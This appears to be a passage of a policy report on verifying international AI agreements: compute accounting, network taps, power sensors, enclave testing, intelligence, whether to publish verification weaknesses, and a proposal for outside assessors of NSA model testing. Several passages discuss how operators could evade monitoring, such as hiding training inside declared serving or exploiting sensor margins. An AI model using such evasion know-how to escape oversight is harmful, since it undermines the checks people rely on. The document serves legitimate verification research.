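Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. In "compute accounting", the operator keeps a register of every job, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 20,000 chips running for 90 days supply 43.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm 95 per cent of them, the rest equals 1,000 chips running for the whole period. Baker and colleagues count only work on thousands of chips as large-scale, so this operator would pass.

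To check the register, inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs. In one design, described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, devices called network taps record the traffic between machines, and the operator commits to the records before anyone knows which ones inspectors will pick. Inspectors then examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. If 1 per cent of the records are false and inspectors check 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. But AI chips can give slightly different results each time they run the same job, so inspectors would have to allow some mismatch, and a cheating operator could try to pass off false records as normal variation.

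Power sensors are a cruder check that needs no access to the traffic. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for the group to take part in a large training run.

An agreement might instead require tests of a model's abilities. Some chips have a secure area that runs only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could test a model there without copying it, and the owner would not see the test. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a determined government, and they consider the science of testing models immature.

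Finally, verification can draw on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, which Baker and colleagues count as three of their six "layers" of verification. The other three are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. By the companies' own lists, at least 287 people contributed to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a violation or reveal one in an interview. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts methods by how much cooperation they need, and puts national technical means among those that need little or none.

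The table's right-hand column is based on the concerns of the people who proposed the methods. The middle column is a judgement about what could safely be published.

| Method | What could be published | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and chip counts | Procedures, camera designs, agreed totals | Details of a site that inspectors don't need |
| Location checks by chips | The protocol and the chip's security design | Each chip's private key |
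| Network taps and power sensors | Designs, software, measurements from test machines | Model weights, code and users' data |
| Rerunning sampled jobs | The procedure and the sample size | The operator's models and data |
| Tests of a model | Methods and some results | The model's weights and any dangerous test tasks |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Rules, rewards and protections | The reports, which should go to inspectors only |
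| National intelligence | Conclusions, sometimes with evidence | Sources and methods |

Most of these methods do not work yet. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority to need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other authors, also finds that the methods vary in maturity. It sorts them into approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and discusses how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust.

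### Open research beside secret operations

The division of labour between ARPA's open research and AFTAC's secret network is a reasonable model for AI. DARPA's AI Forge and the NSA's classified testing could come to divide the work in a similar way. Baker and colleagues name DARPA, government AI institutes and philanthropists as possible funders of verification research, and suggest that intelligence agencies help by trying to defeat the proposed designs.

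The old arrangement kept officials honest only because seismologists had their own recordings. AI researchers are in some ways better placed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies whether the electric current flowing into a chip shows what the chip is doing. The measurements come from one commercial Nvidia H200 chip with sensors supplied by a company, Amodo Design, and a research training programme supported the work. The traces cover AI training, AI serving (answering requests) and unrelated computing, including periods of training that the experimenter hid inside declared serving. The experimenter therefore knew what the chip was running, while seismologists rarely had such ground truth because no university could set off a nuclear explosion to calibrate its instruments. A data centre has thousands of chips, though, and only companies and governments can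 run the experiment at that scale.

Security funding could do more damage to trust abroad. The United States did not tell participating countries the full surveillance purpose of its standard seismograph network, and China stayed out. Beijing would be even more suspicious of a network tap designed with money from US Cyber Command. Chinese engineers would want to take it apart, and AI Forge's rules make it hard for foreign researchers to join a team. American security agencies can pay for basic research on taps and sensors, but a version for Chinese data centres probably needs other sponsors and Chinese co-designers.

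The open literature already has a gap where verification touches intelligence. Baker and colleagues list research problems for the three technical layers of their system but none for whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, partly because their paper is unclassified. Half of the system therefore has no public research agenda. This gap is hard to avoid for intelligence, but economists and lawyers could study whistleblower rewards openly.

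### Should verification researchers publish the weaknesses?

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification research could guide evaders. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes further and would restrict research that endangers the treaty's verification. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI.

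Classifying research on how to defeat monitoring systems could suppress much useful work, because that research is how people find the systems' weaknesses. In 1959 RAND published decoupling, a method of hiding underground nuclear tests, and experimenters then tested how well it worked. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a laboratory that does 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware, which is easier to study and whose makers are more willing to fix flaws. Secrecy would also keep little from a rival government whose own engineers can buy the same chips. The case for restriction is stronger for a specific flaw in equipment that inspectors have already installed, at least until someone repairs it.

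The dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests is the best argument for publishing calibration data, because the US government's secret correction stayed too small for about nine years. A formula that estimates the amount of AI training from a data centre's power use could go wrong in the same way, so its constants should be public from the start.

Whether to publish operating limits depends on the verification method. Publishing the size of a random sample gives a cheat almost no help, because the cheat has committed to the records before learning which ones inspectors will choose. A sensor's margin of error is more useful to a cheat. A 5 per cent margin at a site with 100,000 chips could hide 5,000 of them, enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale work. But two governments running a system jointly can't keep the margin secret, since both need it to interpret the readings.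 The remedy is a smaller margin, which may require a sensor or tap on every chip. That would mean millions of devices, since Nvidia alone was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million of its H100 chips in 2024. Limits are worth hiding mainly for sensors that one country runs by itself, such as AFTAC's.

### The Federation's plan for outside assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed a change to the NSA's secret testing under Executive Order 14409 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu argues that nobody outside can catch errors when one agency both helps set the standard and applies it. A mistake could hold back a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Companies also have less reason to volunteer for a test they cannot examine.

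Liu would bring in federally funded research and development centres, which are nonprofit or university-run institutes that work mainly for the government. The candidates are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The agencies would still write the benchmark. A company that volunteered would give its model to one of the centres, which would test it on isolated computers and keep full logs. The centre would send its sponsoring agency a classified report rating the model "exceeds threshold", "undetermined" or "does not exceed threshold" on each standard. The NSA director would read the report and decide.

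The model for this is FedRAMP, the government's security review of cloud computing services. Accredited assessors examine a service, and an agency official decides whether to accept the risk.

| Group | Sees the benchmark? | Sees the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies that write it | Yes | The sponsoring agency and the NSA do |
| Cleared staff at the assessing centre | Yes | Yes, they write it |
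| The company | No | The proposal does not say |
| The public | No | No |

Liu would publish only the criteria for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to a powerful model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the criteria after public comment. A partner might have to show, for example, that it serves critical infrastructure, can protect the model and will log its use. A commercial relationship with the developer would not justify access. Liu wanted the criteria published before officials chose any partners, but officials had been sending companies the names of approved partners since June.

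The plan would probably improve the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it would cost $30–75 million in the first year, three to seven times the yearly budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. The Federation allows 20 to 30 staff-years for 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or about one staff-year each. To finish within the order's 30 days, about a dozen people would have to work full time on each model.

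The assessors would be independent of the AI companies, since their contracts restrict outside work, but much less so of the government. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would sponsor them, assign their work and pay for it. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated" but thinks them better than the present system. JASON survived the loss of its Pentagon contract because another agency took it on. A centre that depends on one department for most of its work would find it harder to survive such a loss.

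The assessors would also have no way to disagree publicly, because if the NSA director overruled them, the disagreement would stay classified. They would test models against the benchmark, but the plan doesn't require them to judge whether the benchmark measures the right things. The test-ban panels of 2002 and 2012 had more freedom, because the National Academies chose the members and published their reports. A small addition would bring the plan closer to that arrangement. The centres could issue an unclassified statement each year saying how many models they had tested, how often the director had departed from their verdicts, and whether they thought the benchmark was sound. An assessor could then object to a misleading statement without revealing any test questions.

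Other proposals would make more of the work public. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, an article in Tech Policy Press, suggests keeping the attack tests classified but publishing a simple screen, such as an amount of computation, so that developers know whether they face a review. Export controls on chips already use similar public measures. A public screen would be cruder than the secret tests, and companies could design around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a research centre, sponsored by the Commerce Department, that would develop ways to measure AI models. The centre could employ assessors outside the security agencies.

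### Evidence that both sides can check

Arms control evidence was most useful when the accused country could examine it too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. Both governments could accept the detector because inspectors used it to settle one agreed question and it disturbed the missile crews very little.

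Several AI proposals aim for the same thing. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines simple monitoring hardware in each country's data centres with a shared data centre, inspected by both sides, that could check one country's records without showing them to the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains an openly published design for a box that would capture all traffic in and out of a group of AI chips. The designs of such devices almost have to be published, because neither government would install a device whose workings it could not study.

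Cryptography may also help. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct without revealing the data. A government could in principle use this to show that a training run stayed under a limit while keeping the model secret. That would spare governments some of the choice the United States faced over satellite photographs, between showing the evidence and protecting the source. The proof covers only the data the government supplies, however, so inspectors would still have to make sure that nothing was missing.

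Daley (2026), in the commentary *Proving the Negative*, doubts that technology can fully remove the conflict between assurance and secrecy. Daley argues that each gain in assurance may expose something valuable, and that better AI analysis makes this worse because it can infer more from the same records. A log of power use that shows whether a company is training a model may soon also show what kind of model it is. Agreed limits on what inspectors may keep would reduce the problem, but governments will disagree about how much assurance is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

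Joint verification work can start before any treaty. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, recommends using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and having national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment is an encouraging precedent, but it also shows how easily a government can refuse to publish the results. An AI equivalent could be a staged violation in which US and Chinese engineers hide a training run in a test data centre, try to find it with each verification method and publish what they missed.

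### Counting data centres from public records

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates of the capacity of large AI data centres based on building permits, company documents and satellite images. Its work is an open counterpart to national technical means. Governments can also use intercepted messages and informants, but anyone can read and dispute Epoch AI's reasoning.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the smallest site that public sources can reliably reveal at roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100.) That figure comes from a single open study. Smaller sites may be visible too, but a well-hidden one might escape detection at any size, and the paper leaves active concealment largely unexplored.

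An analyst estimates a site's capacity from images of its buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. The analyst converts these to electrical power, then to a number of chips, then to computing power, and each conversion adds error. Suppose, for illustration, that each could be off by a factor of 1.3 in either direction and that the errors are independent. The combined factor is then 1.3 raised to the power √3, or about 1.6, so a site estimated at 100,000 H100-equivalents could have anything from about 63,000 to 158,000. This is somewhat better than the factor of two that American officials gave for Soviet yields. It is precise enough to rank the largest sites but not to show that a country has kept to a limit within 10 per cent.

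Errors that all run in the same direction are more dangerous, as they were in the yield dispute. Some chips do much less computing per watt than others, so an analyst who applied the ratio for the best American chips to Chinese sites with less efficient ones would overestimate the computing at every one of them. Epoch AI's openness helps because a critic who knows the chips can correct the ratio.

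Public records also provide little information about what a data centre is for, just as a photograph of a silo does not show whether it contains a missile. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement. A government could build data centres underground or under water, or divide the work among many ordinary-looking sites. Hiding a site is risky, though, because few companies have built data centres under water and their staff might disclose it.

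Open estimates will probably be most useful for judging accusations. If the United States accused China of having an undeclared 500-megawatt site, outside analysts could look for it, as they did for missile silos. They could do little to check a claim about a 5-megawatt site, just as open seismic data could not settle the claim about Lop Nur.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Mauricio Baker, who also led the "six layers" study, makes the case for the comparison in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). The paper reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that the foreseeable problems of AI verification could be reduced to levels that arms control has managed before. That would take preparation, including affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets and an early, incomplete verification system that governments could extend later. The argument applies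 to AI that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer.

Daley calls the analogy to arms control "methodological, not strategic". Some nuclear treaties rested on both sides accepting that neither could win a nuclear war. A country that thinks a lead in AI could become permanent has no comparable reason to hold back, and no monitoring system will give it one. This is a sound objection to expecting a treaty, but the lessons about publication still hold because they concern how researchers find errors and whether anyone believes the researchers.

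Fujimoto and Benz, who work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, raise a more scientific objection. Arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and nobody has an equivalent for predicting whether an AI system will cause harm. They are right about tests of a model's behaviour. Two competent laboratories can test the same model and disagree because one found a better way to prompt it. The objection applies much less to compute accounting, which deals with physical things such as chips, cables and power lines.

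Governments ran the nuclear programmes, while private companies build most AI models and hold the data about them. A seismologist in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without permission, but outsiders can test an American model only through the service the company sells, unless the company publishes the weights. Both governments and companies can therefore keep AI information secret, and declassifying a government's results would not release a company's. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for its scientific advisers, notes that several governments require developers to report on their own models, and that this does not replace outside checks.

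AI testers have more reason for secrecy than seismologists had for their methods. A model can train on published test questions, and some questions contain working attacks, whereas publishing Sykes's formula for the yield of Soviet bombs did not change how the bombs behaved.

That secrecy need not last long, because AI tests go out of date quickly. A yield formula from the 1980s still works at Semipalatinsk because the rock there has not changed, but a hacking test may be too easy for the best models within a year, and a sensor calibrated on one generation of chips may need new data for the next. Agencies could retire old questions and release them once companies had fixed the flaws involved. The CORONA photographs were still secret more than twenty years after the cameras were retired, but an AI agency that waited even two years would be releasing material of only historical interest. Security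 review can also take too long. The 2012 test-ban study spent about a year in review, by which time several new generations of AI models would have appeared.

Earthquakes also gave seismologists thousands of free signals to practise on, and civilian employers who wanted their skills. AI inspectors have no natural equivalent. The nearest substitute is ordinary commercial computing, such as weather simulation or video processing, which inspectors would have to tell apart from AI training, but only the companies that run it have good records of it. Governments that want an independent community of AI inspectors will have to pay for the practice data as well as the research, and then let people outside the agencies use it.
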